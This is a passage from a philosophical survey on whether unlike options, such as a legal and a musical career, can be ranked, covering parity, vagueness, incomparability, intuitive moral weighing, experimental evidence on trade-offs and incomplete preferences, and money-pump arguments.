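This is a stronger reason to hope that a ranking exists than to believe that one does. Regan was also using "good" in the philosopher G. E. Moore's sense, meaning good absolutely rather than good for someone or good as a career. A person could accept Regan's conclusion about absolute goodness and still doubt that L and C can be ranked as careers.

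### The evidence of comparative words

Dorr and colleagues defend full comparability without relying on any theory of value. Their evidence is the way people use comparative words such as "better", "funnier" and "healthier". They argue for a principle they call Comparability, in which F stands for any adjective that comes in degrees:

*Of any two things that are each at least as F as themselves, one must be at least as F as the other.*

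The condition at the start excludes pairs like the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two, because the square root of two isn't as tall as anything, including itself. For all other pairs, the principle implies that one thing is more F than the other or that they are equally F, so it rules out parity as well as incomparability.

If you hear that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, you will infer that Kyle's is better. But if the two papers could be on a par or incomparable, this inference would be a mistake, since Taylor's paper could then be neither as good as Kyle's nor worse. People don't make this kind of inference about every relation. For example, nobody infers that your computer is part of my carburettor from the fact that my carburettor is not part of your computer.

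An opponent could reply that anyone who compares two papers takes for granted that they are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with "if" clauses, which preserve what a speaker takes for granted. Someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down" still assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. But someone who says "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" doesn't seem to assume anything about how the papers compare.

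Their other main argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which implies that a good career is better than one that isn't good. In a long row of clarinettists' careers, each paying $10 a year more than the one before, some careers are good and some aren't, so somewhere a career that isn't good is next to one that is. If small-improvement cases exist at all, they should exist all along the row, so some legal career should be incomparable with both of these neighbours. If that legal career is good, it is better than the neighbour that isn't good. If it isn't good, the good neighbour is better than it. Either way, it is comparable with one of them.

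Believers in incomparability could say that small-improvement cases happen not to occur at exactly this point. But the same argument works for "very good" and "extremely good", so they would need an exception at each of those boundaries too, and it is hard to see why weighing music against money should stop being difficult there.

Carlson and Risberg's *In defense of value incomparability* (2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. Johan Gustafsson had already rejected the principle for "good" because, given some further assumptions about value, it conflicts with incomparability. An example makes this rejection more plausible. Suppose a good career is one that is better than some standard career. A legal career that is on a par with the standard is then not good, but it may also be on a par with a musical career that is slightly better than the standard. The musical career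 is then good and the legal one is not, yet neither is better than the other. This reply implies that most people are wrong about something they find obvious, which is that a good career is better than one that isn't good. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues draw further controversial conclusions from Comparability, and they acknowledge that opponents may treat these as more reasons to reject it.

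Even if the linguistic argument succeeds, it shows only that one of the three familiar relations holds between L and C, not that there is a hidden fact about which one. Dorr and colleagues themselves explain hard cases by vagueness. People may say of a balding man that he isn't bald but isn't not bald either. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, so they must mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Likewise, someone who says that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good may mean only that none of these relations definitely holds.

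### A vague ranking

The most influential argument for vagueness comes from the philosopher John Broome. Like Chang, he keeps C fixed and lines up versions of the legal career in order of salary, an arrangement he calls a standard configuration. Some of these legal careers are better than C, some are worse, and those in a zone between them are neither. If the zone contains just one career, Broome counts it as equally as good as C. The small-improvement argument suggests the zone contains more than one, since both L and L+ seem to be in it.

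Broome distinguishes two kinds of zone. In a hard zone, it is false that the legal careers are better than C, and false that C is better than them. In a soft zone, these claims are neither true nor false, because "better" is vague. Believers in parity or incomparability think that L and L+ are in a hard zone.

Broome argued in 1997 that there are no hard zones. Suppose there is one from $80,000 to $120,000. Its edges must be blurred, because nobody believes that the legal career becomes better than C at one exact salary. Suppose the upper edge runs from $120,000 to $140,000, and let M be the legal career that pays $130,000.

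1. M is a borderline case of being better than C, so it is not false that M is better than C.
2. M pays more than every career in the hard zone, so it is false that C is better than M.
3. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y.
4. So it is true that M is better than C.

This contradicts the assumption that M is a borderline case. The same reasoning applies to every career in the upper edge and, reversed, to every career in the lower edge. A hard zone would therefore need sharp edges, which it cannot have if "better" is vague. Broome concludes that all the careers between the definitely worse and the definitely better are cases of vagueness.

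Step 3 is his "collapsing principle", and the whole argument depends on it. The principle has some appeal. M might be better than C, but C cannot be better than M, so M seems to have the advantage in goodness, and that seems enough to make it better.

But Luke Elson found a convincing counterexample. He prefers to spend his holidays in large countries, and size makes no other difference to him, so all large countries are equally good and so are all countries that aren't large. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland cannot be better than France, but it is not false that France is better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is better, so it is large. But France cannot be better than China either, and it is not false that China is better than France. By the same principle, China is better, so France is not large, which contradicts the first result.

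Dorr and colleagues give another counterexample. Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and at some moment it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. The statue is also not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, so the principle also implies that it is lighter than the two combined. But the crown is either wholly part of the statue or not part of it at all, so the statue cannot be both heavier than the original bronze and lighter than the bronze and crown together.

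In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Broome accepts Elson's proof that the principle isn't always true. But he replies that Elson's preference is contrived and doesn't create a hard zone, because a country exactly as large as France is equally good. Other philosophers have weakened the principle so that its conclusion is only that x is better than y *or* equally good. Elson's example doesn't refute this version, which still rules out hard zones, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it.

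He relies instead on two other considerations, both stated in terms of sharpenings. A sharpening is one precise way of drawing the boundary of a vague word, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. On every sharpening of "better", either L is better than C, C is better than L, or they are equally good. So it is definitely true that one of these relations holds, though none of them definitely does.

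Broome's idea of gradation is that L+ should stand somewhat higher relative to C than L does, even if neither is definitely better than C. Vagueness explains this, because L+ may be better than C on more sharpenings than L is. In a hard zone, L and L+ would have the same standing against C, because it would be false that either is better than C. Broome concedes that this argument is inconclusive, because believers in hard zones might find another source of gradation.

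The other consideration involves a sequence of choices. Broome's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between caring for his mother in occupied France and joining the Free French forces in Britain, but the choice between careers illustrates the point too. Suppose someone turns down L+ for C on Monday, then gives up C for L on Tuesday. She ends up with L when she could have had L+, which is better. On any sharpening, either L+ is better than C or C is better than L, because if C is at least as good as L+, it must be better than L. So she definitely chose wrongly on one of the two days, though there may be no answer as to which. Broome thinks this is the right verdict, and he argues that believers in hard zones struggle to explain what she did wrong.

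Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), answers that she did nothing wrong. Chang thinks people should be free to change the direction of their lives, even at some loss, and that hard cases are where they can do so rationally. She also doubts that all hard cases fit Broome's configuration, because a small change to a career can introduce a new consideration or upset how its parts fit together. The disagreement about the sequence is therefore partly about what rationality requires over time, which an argument about the meaning of "better" cannot settle by itself.

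Some defenders of vagueness avoid the collapsing principle and appeal to parsimony, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Everyone accepts that value words can be vague, so if vagueness also explains why people cannot rank L and C, we don't need incomparability or a fourth relation. Elson adds that people's uncertainty about how to trade off the different parts of a value is a reason to suspect vagueness, and that opponents should explain why vagueness isn't the cause. Chang replies that political philosophers, for example, argue about how much weight to give the parts of justice, and they don't take themselves to be choosing between ways to make a word precise. Parsimony favours vagueness only if vagueness explains everything about hard cases, and Chang argues that it doesn't.

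### Does stipulation settle it?

Suppose the actor Jason Statham is a borderline case of baldness. We could settle whether he is bald by stipulating that "bald" applies to him, and there would be nothing more to find out. But if you cannot choose between careers L and C and you stipulate that L is better, you have not settled how they compare. Chang calls what remains unsettled "resolutional remainder". Her own example is a choice between investment banking and interior design, and she applies the argument to vagueness in the world as well as in language.

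Some philosophers suggest that the question only seems to stay open because so much depends on a career, or because other sensible people might stipulate differently. Chang replies that the question also stays open when the stakes are low, and that this openness is not a feeling of unease. If a teacher stipulates that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's very different one, she has not settled which is more beautiful. Another suggestion is that stipulation can settle who counts as bald but not this question, because this question is about value and baldness is not. Chang responds that vagueness would then no longer explain why the question stays open, since we could sharpen our words and still face the same question.

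Her contrast is less clear when the vague word is itself about value. Dorr and colleagues had already criticised an earlier version of it by imagining two series of careers, one legal and one musical, that each get steadily better. Suppose we alternate between the two series to make a single row, so that each career seems neither better nor worse than the next. For any two neighbours, most people would deny that the second is a good career while the first isn't. But the row starts with a bad career and ends with a good one, so at least one of these denials must be false. This is typical of vagueness. Yet an arbitrary decision about where good careers begin doesn't seem to settle the matter any better than an arbitrary decision about L and C does.

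Chang accepts that "a good life" may be vague, and says we can draw the line arbitrarily among very similar lives. But neighbouring careers in this row differ in kind. Either drawing a line arbitrarily can leave a question open even when a term is merely vague, or "good career" is more than vague here. The first seems at least as likely. If it is right, resolutional remainder does not show that L and C are more than a borderline case.

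### No ranking at all

Joseph Raz allows that language sometimes leaves it indeterminate how two things compare, but he treats incomparability as a separate possibility. If L and C are incomparable, there is no hidden ranking, and vague language isn't the reason we can't rank them. The legal career offers more money and perhaps more influence, while the musical one offers more beauty and perhaps more pleasure in the work. Both are good in their own ways, and nothing determines how much of one kind of goodness makes up for a loss of the other. Raz can say that we can't find an exact rate of exchange because there isn't one, while an epistemicist has to believe that one exists but nobody can discover it.

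Raz also thought that some incomparability is built into our relationships. As Andersson and Herlitz explain, he held that having certain relationships requires refusing to exchange them for money. On this view, if you would consider selling your evenings with your spouse at the right price, you don't have quite the relationship you thought you had. Elizabeth Anderson similarly argued that two goods are incomparable when it makes no sense to weigh them overall. She expected this to happen when the goods meet a standard in very different ways, neither meets it to a much greater degree, and neither way is superior.

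Anderson's conditions fit L and C quite well, but Raz's point about relationships fits them badly, because a musician doesn't betray music by wondering what salary would tempt her into law. Even when people are right to refuse a comparison, the options may still be comparable. For example, you may be right to refuse to put a price on a friendship even though it is worth more to you than any sum you are likely to be offered.

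If L and C are incomparable, some philosophers think nobody can justify choosing one over the other. On a standard account of rational choice, choosing an option is rational only if it is at least as good as every alternative, and neither L nor C would pass this test. Chang holds that a choice is rational because of how the options compare, so if no positive relation holds between them, the chooser has nothing to base the choice on. A music lover would still have reasons for choosing C and reasons for choosing L, but nothing would relate the two sets of reasons.

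If L and C were equally good, their equality would justify tossing a coin, because she would lose nothing overall whichever way it landed, but she cannot say that if they are incomparable. Regan took this kind of worry as a reason to reject incomparability. Raz did not, because he thought people can still choose rationally between incomparable options. Many decision theorists also use a less demanding test, which requires only that an option be no worse than any alternative.

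### Which predictions could tell the views apart?

The table applies each view to L and C. It assumes the careers are not close to the edge of any zone, where every view except the first has to allow for some vagueness.

| View | More information | A small raise for L | Stipulating that L is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ranking | Would settle the question, if anyone could get it | Would tip the ranking at some exact salary, perhaps unnoticed | Could be mistaken, so the question stays open |
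| Vague ranking | Would not help once the facts about the careers are in | Brings L closer to being definitely better | Settles the question |
| Incomparability | Would only confirm that there is no ranking | Need not change how L stands to C | Would be false |
| Parity | Would only confirm that neither is better | Need not change how L stands to C | Would be false |

More information could in principle distinguish a hidden ranking from a vague one or none. Derek Parfit held that the imprecision he believed in would remain even if we knew all the facts. If someone has spent ten years in each career and still finds neither better, that is some evidence against a hidden ranking. However, an epistemicist can say that she knows all about both careers but not the right way to weigh them. The evidence is strongest when the chooser's own judgment settles the question, as it does when she decides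 which drink tastes better to her.

Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, one particular hair makes the difference between being bald and not. If they are right, a vague ranking is also a hidden one, and we could not tell the two apart however much we learned about the careers.

Very large improvements distinguish the views better than small ones, since each view can explain why L+ doesn't seem better than C. Most people agree that a high enough salary would make the legal career better, so there must be some trade-off between money and music, even if it is hidden or vague. If no improvement of that kind could ever be enough, however large, vagueness would be a much harder explanation to defend, because there would be no boundary between enough and not enough that could be vague. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments*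 explores arguments of this sort and concludes that, whether or not strict incomparability exists, some options that combine a good feature with a bad one are not positive, negative or even fairly neutral overall.

The stipulation test separates vagueness from the other three views. If Chang is right that the question about L and C stays open after we stipulate an answer, that counts against vagueness, but it doesn't favour parity over a hidden ranking or incomparability, which would also explain it. None of the three tests distinguishes parity from incomparability. For that, we would need an argument that the careers are comparable, such as Chang's chain of sculptors, or a reason to think that people can justify choosing between the careers in a way they could not if no positive relation held.

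## How far can intuitive judgement be trusted to weigh unlike values?

A person choosing between the lawyer's career and the clarinettist's must weigh money against music, whether the two careers are on a par, incomparable or ranked in a way nobody can see. Most people do this without a formula. The claim that they can is one of the three senses of "intuitive comparability". Philosophers have long disagreed about how much moral theory can rest on this ability, and psychologists and economists have tested parts of it.

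### Ross on weighing duties

The best-known defence of intuitive weighing comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross thought that morality contains several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not injuring them. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each always counts in favour of an action but may be outweighed by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) regards this idea as the most innovative part of his theory. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend and on the way come across someone hurt in a road accident. You have a prima facie duty to keep the promise and another to help, and what you should do depends on which is weightier in this case.

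Ross gave no formula for weighing duties against each other. He thought that the duty not to injure people is generally more binding than the duty to help them. But according to *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, a set of university notes, he held that no ranking of the duties fits every situation, so people have to judge each case separately. *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* (Skelton, 2024) notes that Ross believed in a plurality of goods as well as duties, so the same difficulty arises when someone weighs knowledge against pleasure.

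Ross compared our knowledge of prima facie duties to our knowledge of the axioms of geometry. He thought it self-evident, on reflection, that having made a promise is a reason to keep it, but he did not claim the same certainty about how to weigh such duties against each other. He considered a judgement about what to do in a particular case to be a fallible opinion, and he thought a person who acts on it takes a moral risk.

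### Rawls's priority problem

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, John Rawls (1999) uses "intuitionism" for any view with several basic principles that can conflict and no rule for weighing them, so that people strike the balance that seems right. He thought such a view leaves out something essential. He considers people who agree that a society should increase total well-being and distribute it equally, but disagree about how much each aim matters.

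Suppose policy A scores 100 for total well-being and 40 for equality, while policy B scores 80 and 70. If w is the weight on total well-being and 1 − w the weight on equality, A's overall score is 40 + 60w and B's is 70 + 10w, so A scores higher only if w is above 0.6. Two people who accept both principles and agree on every fact about the policies will still support different policies if one sets w at 0.7 and the other at 0.5. Rawls calls finding reasons for such weights the priority problem, and he thinks rational discussion ends if nobody can give any.

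Rawls tried to rely less on intuition, without claiming that intuitionism is false. For example, he put some principles in strict order, so that a society must secure equal basic liberties before it considers economic gains. An intuitionist can reply that people accept or reject a rule like this by asking whether its verdicts seem right. Rawls himself limited the priority of liberty to reasonably favourable conditions, because in a desperately poor society it is much more plausible that some economic gain could justify a loss of liberty. He accepted that every theory of justice has to rely on intuition somewhere.

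Disagreement about weights also doesn't show that there is no right answer. The person who sets w at 0.7 may never have considered what extreme inequality does to friendships or elections, and an opponent can point this out without a formula. *Rawls, Intuitionism and the Priority Problem* (2011) adds that Rawls's picture of intuitionism is odd, because he treats it only as a sceptical doctrine that denies that priority rules are possible. Ross was mainly making a positive claim, that there are several real duties, and he allowed that some are usually weightier than others.

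These replies show that Rawls cannot do without intuitive weighing, but not that people are good at it. Experiments can help test how good they are, as long as we distinguish three possible findings: that people can give an answer, that their answers are consistent with one another, and that their answers are correct. For example, a dog-show judge who judges only by tail length will always have an answer and never contradict herself, but she will often choose the wrong dog.

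### Soldiers and civilians

The best evidence of consistency comes from Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked 1,745 US adults to imagine a war that one country is certain to win. That country can end the war sooner, and so save soldiers, by bombing the other country's civilians. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if it bombs nobody, and almost none will die if it kills 4 million civilians. Between these extremes, the bombing saves about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants chose the option they felt was morally right.

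Each participant judged 21 scenarios, with different numbers of lives at stake, and then judged them all again with one fact changed. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the army had conscripted the soldiers. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Fifteen of the scenarios offered compromises as well as the two extremes, and 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once.

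Guzmán and colleagues checked the answers against the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to test whether a series of choices could come from a single ranking. Suppose someone lets 7 million soldiers die because saving them would mean killing 2 million civilians. She must think sparing 2 million civilians is at least as right as saving 7 million soldiers, and therefore better than saving 6 million. In another scenario, she kills 4 million civilians to save 6 million soldiers, although she could have spared 2 million of the civilians and still saved 3 million soldiers. Now she must think saving 6 million soldiers is better than sparing 2 million civilians, so no single ranking allows both choices.

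In the baseline version, 71% of participants never broke the axiom, while simulated participants who chose at random broke it a median of 61 times. Some of this consistency is trivial, because a person who always spares every civilian can't break the axiom. But 59% of the participants who made compromises in the baseline version never broke it either.

The researchers also fitted a formula to the average answers. If c civilians and s soldiers survive, the rightness of the outcome is

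v = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ).

Here α is the weight on civilians' lives, and σ measures how strongly the answers respond when each civilian death saves more soldiers. With σ estimated at about 2, the formula reduces to roughly v = √(αc) + √((1−α)s). Because square roots grow ever more slowly, saving some of each group scores higher than saving all of one. The estimate of α was 0.61 in the baseline version, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In the scenario with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians, the best outcome under the baseline weights spares about 2 million civilians and saves about 3 million soldiers. If the soldiers volunteered, the best outcome spares about 2.9 million civilians and saves 1.6 million soldiers.

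Guzmán and colleagues think that an unconscious system weighs the lives and delivers the result as a feeling. They presented this as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene, who explains moral dilemmas as conflicts between an emotional alarm about harming people and a reasoned count of lives. Greene answered that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) responds that no version of his theory explains such consistent compromises.

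They had also argued that conscious reasoning couldn't explain the results, because a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between outcomes. That doesn't seem to follow. A participant who always spares half the civilians doesn't need to track any of these relations, yet her choices are perfectly consistent apart from rounding. The halfway option always makes c × s largest, so she chooses exactly as someone trying to maximise that product would. Her rule doesn't fit the average answers, since participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers. But some participants may have followed simple rules like hers, and if so, their consistency is not evidence about intuition.

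The study also provides little evidence about unlike values, because soldiers and civilians are both people and the scenarios counted both in lives. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making*, an eye-tracking study from 2025, points out that real moral choices lack such a clear exchange rate. According to *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, research on more varied values, such as loyalty and fairness, has usually compared people's questionnaire scores without asking anyone to choose between the values.

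Consistency doesn't solve Rawls's problem either. In the war study, 367 participants each gave the same extreme answer every time, in both versions. Someone who always spares the civilians and someone who always saves the soldiers are both consistent, but they disagree about all 21 scenarios.

### Answers that depend on how someone asks

If people had settled weights, two ways of asking for the same information should reveal the same weights. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) reports that they often don't. One problem described two road-safety programmes in Israel. The first would result in 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the second would result in 570 and cost $12 million. When asked to choose between them, about two thirds of people chose the first.

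Other people saw the same problem with one of the costs missing, and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million for the first programme, which actually cost $55 million, implied that they preferred the second. Only about 4% of the answers implied a preference for the first programme.

Psychologists call this the prominence effect, because the more important attribute (here casualties) counts for more when people choose than when they fill in a matching value. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports a similar gap between choices and judgements of monetary value, with ratings falling in between. The cause of the effect is less certain. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that people ranked gambles differently when they rated them than when they named prices, but the data didn't fit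 the theory proposed by Tversky and colleagues. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* suggests instead that people give the prominent attribute more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

In the war study, too, the weights changed with the description. But a soldier who volunteered accepted a risk that a conscript did not, which is arguably a moral reason to give his life less protection. Whether a respondent ticks a box or fills in a blank is no reason to value a life more or less. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats reversals of this kind as a sign that people have no clear intuitive preference between some options. If so, someone who asks in only one way may mistake the answer for a settled view.

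### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and a computer keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They had a reason to answer carefully, since they might have to buy a product on the terms they had accepted. On average, the fifth of the students with the highest digits would pay $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one.

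In a second experiment, 132 participants at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would need to hear it again for various lengths of time. Those who had first considered whether they would do so for 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, while those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated this experiment in 2014 and found a much weaker effect, so the exact size of these differences deserves little trust.

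Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Something irrelevant may determine where in the range their first answer falls, and they keep their later answers consistent with it. A person who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted that preferences should be transitive would never violate transitivity, however arbitrary her first choice had been.

This makes the war study harder to interpret. A participant might have had no view about how many soldiers' lives justify killing one civilian, settled on a rate in the first few scenarios and kept to it. The average weights moved in a sensible direction when the soldiers had volunteered, but people may know which way a consideration counts without knowing how much. The business students, for example, put a higher price on the better wine even though their digits influenced both prices.

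### Refusing to make the trade

Sometimes people object to the weighing itself. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, which forbids trading it against ordinary goods or even comparing it with them. They asked 127 students from campus political groups to judge routine transactions, such as paying a cleaner, and "taboo" ones, such as selling votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 2.68 for routine transactions and 4.48 for taboo ones. But libertarians hardly objected to the taboo ones.

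In another experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager who can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 5.71 when Robert thought for a long time and chose the equipment and salaries, and 1.51 when he quickly decided to save Johnny. When he saved Johnny only after long thought, outrage averaged 3.43, so people thought worse of him just for hesitating. Other participants read that Robert had one liver and two dying boys, and they were less outraged when he thought for a long time (3.18) than when he decided quickly (4.37).

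Most people seem to rank Johnny's life above $1 million without difficulty, and they disapprove of a manager who treats the ranking as open. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, propose that sacred values can make a decision easier by removing the need to weigh. *What's bad is easy* reports that people consistently express disapproval of taboo trades, however researchers ask. It concludes that their answers express an attitude more than an economic valuation, even when the answer is a sum of money. This consistency is not evidence that people are good at weighing values, because those who reject a trade outright may not be weighing anything.

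Refusals are also less firm than they sound. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. Robert's decision can easily be redescribed this way. It can look like a choice between a life and money, or between one life and several, because the $1 million could buy equipment that would save other children.

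### When people can say that they don't know

Most experiments on choice make participants pick an option, which hides any inability to rank the options. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) instead let their 639 main participants rank either of two gambles higher, rank both the same or say that they didn't know. Each participant made 50 of these comparisons. The gambles were simple, such as one that pays $9 if a dictionary's word of the day is not a verb and $11 if it is. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's rankings to predict what that person would choose in a new case, and paid bonuses based on those predictions. In making the predictions, they ignored any comparison that the person had been unable to rank.

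Although "don't know" answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons, 39% of participants gave one at least once. They did not seem to be confusing this answer with indifference. When both options were the same gamble, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants mostly answered "don't know" for gambles that differed a lot and "the same" for gambles that were more alike. This fits the philosophers' examples, in which the options differ greatly in kind. When Nielsen and Rigotti showed 200 new participants gambles with some of the amounts hidden or written as complicated sums, 76% said at least once that they didn't know.

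The main participants also made the same 50 comparisons when they had to rank one gamble higher, as people usually must when they supply preference data for training AI systems. Their choices then violated transitivity far more often, and they reversed 14% of the strict preferences they stated when free not to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti think these reversals partly reflect gaps that people don't notice in their own preferences, but acknowledge that mistakes or changing tastes could explain some of them.

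It takes care to distinguish an inability to rank options from indifference or a wish to leave the choice to chance. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 participants choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to choosing as a textbook utility maximiser would, but with some ties, typically more than three. A researcher who doesn't allow ties could mistake them for inconsistency. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants didn't fit a standard class of models with complete preferences. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they preferred to randomise, while the rest fitted both descriptions. Their earlier working paper had reported that about half of all participants behaved as if their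 preferences were incomplete, so separating out the wish to randomise cut that figure to roughly a quarter.

Even so, better tests still find incomplete preferences. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), participants who could put off a choice departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating, rather than by choosing inconsistently. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of those who hesitated better than the standard model did. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a test for choices that no model in several broad classes of complete preferences can explain, and they often found such choices. They concluded that people randomise because they are indifferent, because they want to hedge and because they can't rank the options. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same data,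 and notes that nobody has yet tested a model that allows for both.

Most of these experiments used gambles for money. If people sometimes can't rank two gambles that pay in the same currency, it would be surprising if they could always rank privacy against usefulness. But when a participant says "I don't know", they may have failed to find a ranking that exists, or there may be no ranking, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

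### Could an experiment show that a weighing is correct?

So there is good evidence that people can usually give an answer, and that under some conditions their answers are remarkably consistent, but none of these experiments shows that the answers are correct. Testing that would require an independent standard, such as a scale when people guess the weight of a suitcase. The hotel cook who judges which breakfast will suit which guest gets similar feedback, because guests send back plates they don't like, but people who decide how many soldiers' lives justify killing a civilian get none.

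Experiments can show that intuitive weighing is unreliable in some conditions, but not that it is reliable in the others. If people who choose between road-safety programmes give lives much more weight than otherwise similar people who fill in a missing cost, then at least one method produces wrong weights, assuming that there are right ones. Agreement between different methods would be some reassurance, but people could agree because they share a bias.

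The results fit Ross's view fairly well. He thought it evident that having made a promise is a reason to keep it, but not how much that reason weighs against helping an injured stranger. The business students agreed about which wine was worth more, but their social security numbers influenced the prices they were willing to pay. People who have to weigh privacy against usefulness can reasonably trust a judgement that one option is much better more than they trust an exact rate of exchange. They should trust that judgement still more if they reach it again when the question is framed differently.

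## How can a choice be rational when nothing ranks the options?

Suppose someone has compared the lawyer's career (L) with the clarinettist's (C) as carefully as anyone could and still prefers neither. As before, L pays $100,000 a year, and L+ is the same legal career at $101,000. Neither L nor C passes the textbook test of being at least as good as every alternative, but she still has to answer the law firm by Friday.

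In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson says that a person has a "preferential gap" between two options when they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. Unlike indifference, a gap can remain after a small change in one option's pay. Gustafsson argues that gaps are irrational because someone else can exploit this tolerance of small losses.

### The money pump

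A money pump is a series of trades that leaves a person paying for something she could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's opening example, a dean has three contracts to offer a new professor, whose preferences among them are circular. The professor pays $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers. After three swaps, he has his original contract back and $60 less.

Preferences with gaps allow a similar loss even when they don't run in a circle. In a pair of choices that Broome discusses, our chooser swaps L+ for C one day and C for L the next. She has lost $1,000 a year, although she never swapped for something she liked less than what she gave up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem, in which each choice in a series can seem to serve a person's concerns perfectly well while the series as a whole serves them badly.

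Nothing forces her to make the second swap, however. If she keeps C, the exploiter has merely traded one job for another. Gustafsson therefore builds a pump that is meant to force the loss. In terms of careers, she starts with L+ and knows that she will get up to four offers, which stop as soon as she accepts one:

1. the legal career at $100,000
2. the legal career at $99,000
3. the clarinettist's career, C
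4. a slightly worse version of that career, C−

If she refuses all four, she keeps L+. She has no preference between any of the legal careers and either of the musical ones.

She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she might choose either C− or L+, since she prefers neither. If she refuses C at the third offer, she might end up with C−, which is worse, and can't end up with anything she prefers to C, so accepting C seems safer. At the second offer, then, she is in effect choosing between the $99,000 job and C, and again she might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she might end up with the $99,000 job and can't end up with anything she prefers to the $100,000 one. She therefore accepts the first offer and loses $1,000 a year, though she could have kept L+ by refusing all four offers.

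This reasoning relies on a cautious rule that you shouldn't pass up an option if you might then end up with something worse and can't end up with anything you prefer. Gustafsson derives the rule from several other principles. The most disputed is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on what you have already turned down.

Suppose that, in the simpler pump with two swaps, she is certain that she will refuse L tomorrow and keep C. The rule of caution still forbids her to swap L+ for C today, because accepting L tomorrow would be permissible. Gustafsson accepts this consequence, since his argument assumes nothing about what she expects to do. But she doesn't prefer L+ to C, and it is hard to see why a bad offer that she is sure to refuse should make today's swap irrational. More generally, Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* points out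 that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

### Choosing what nothing beats

The simplest reply is to relax the textbook test so that a person may choose any option that no available alternative beats. L+ and C both pass, but L fails when L+ is available because L+ beats it. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences and proposes a somewhat stricter rule. It removes every beaten option, then any option that the chooser regards as exactly as good as one already removed.

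Both versions let her choose on Friday, but they apply to only one choice at a time. Once she has given up L+, nothing available beats L, so she may swap C for it. The relaxed test therefore permits the two-swap pump, though it doesn't require her to make both swaps. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) report in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that checking whether people follow the test can be computationally hard and may even require an infinite amount of data.

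### Remembering what one gave up

She could avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. After swapping L+ for C, she could not then swap C for L. If she uses this rule only to decide between options when she prefers neither, she never has to choose something she likes less than an available alternative. Without that restriction, she could end up with nothing, because if C fell through and only legal jobs paying less than $101,000 remained, she would have to refuse them all.

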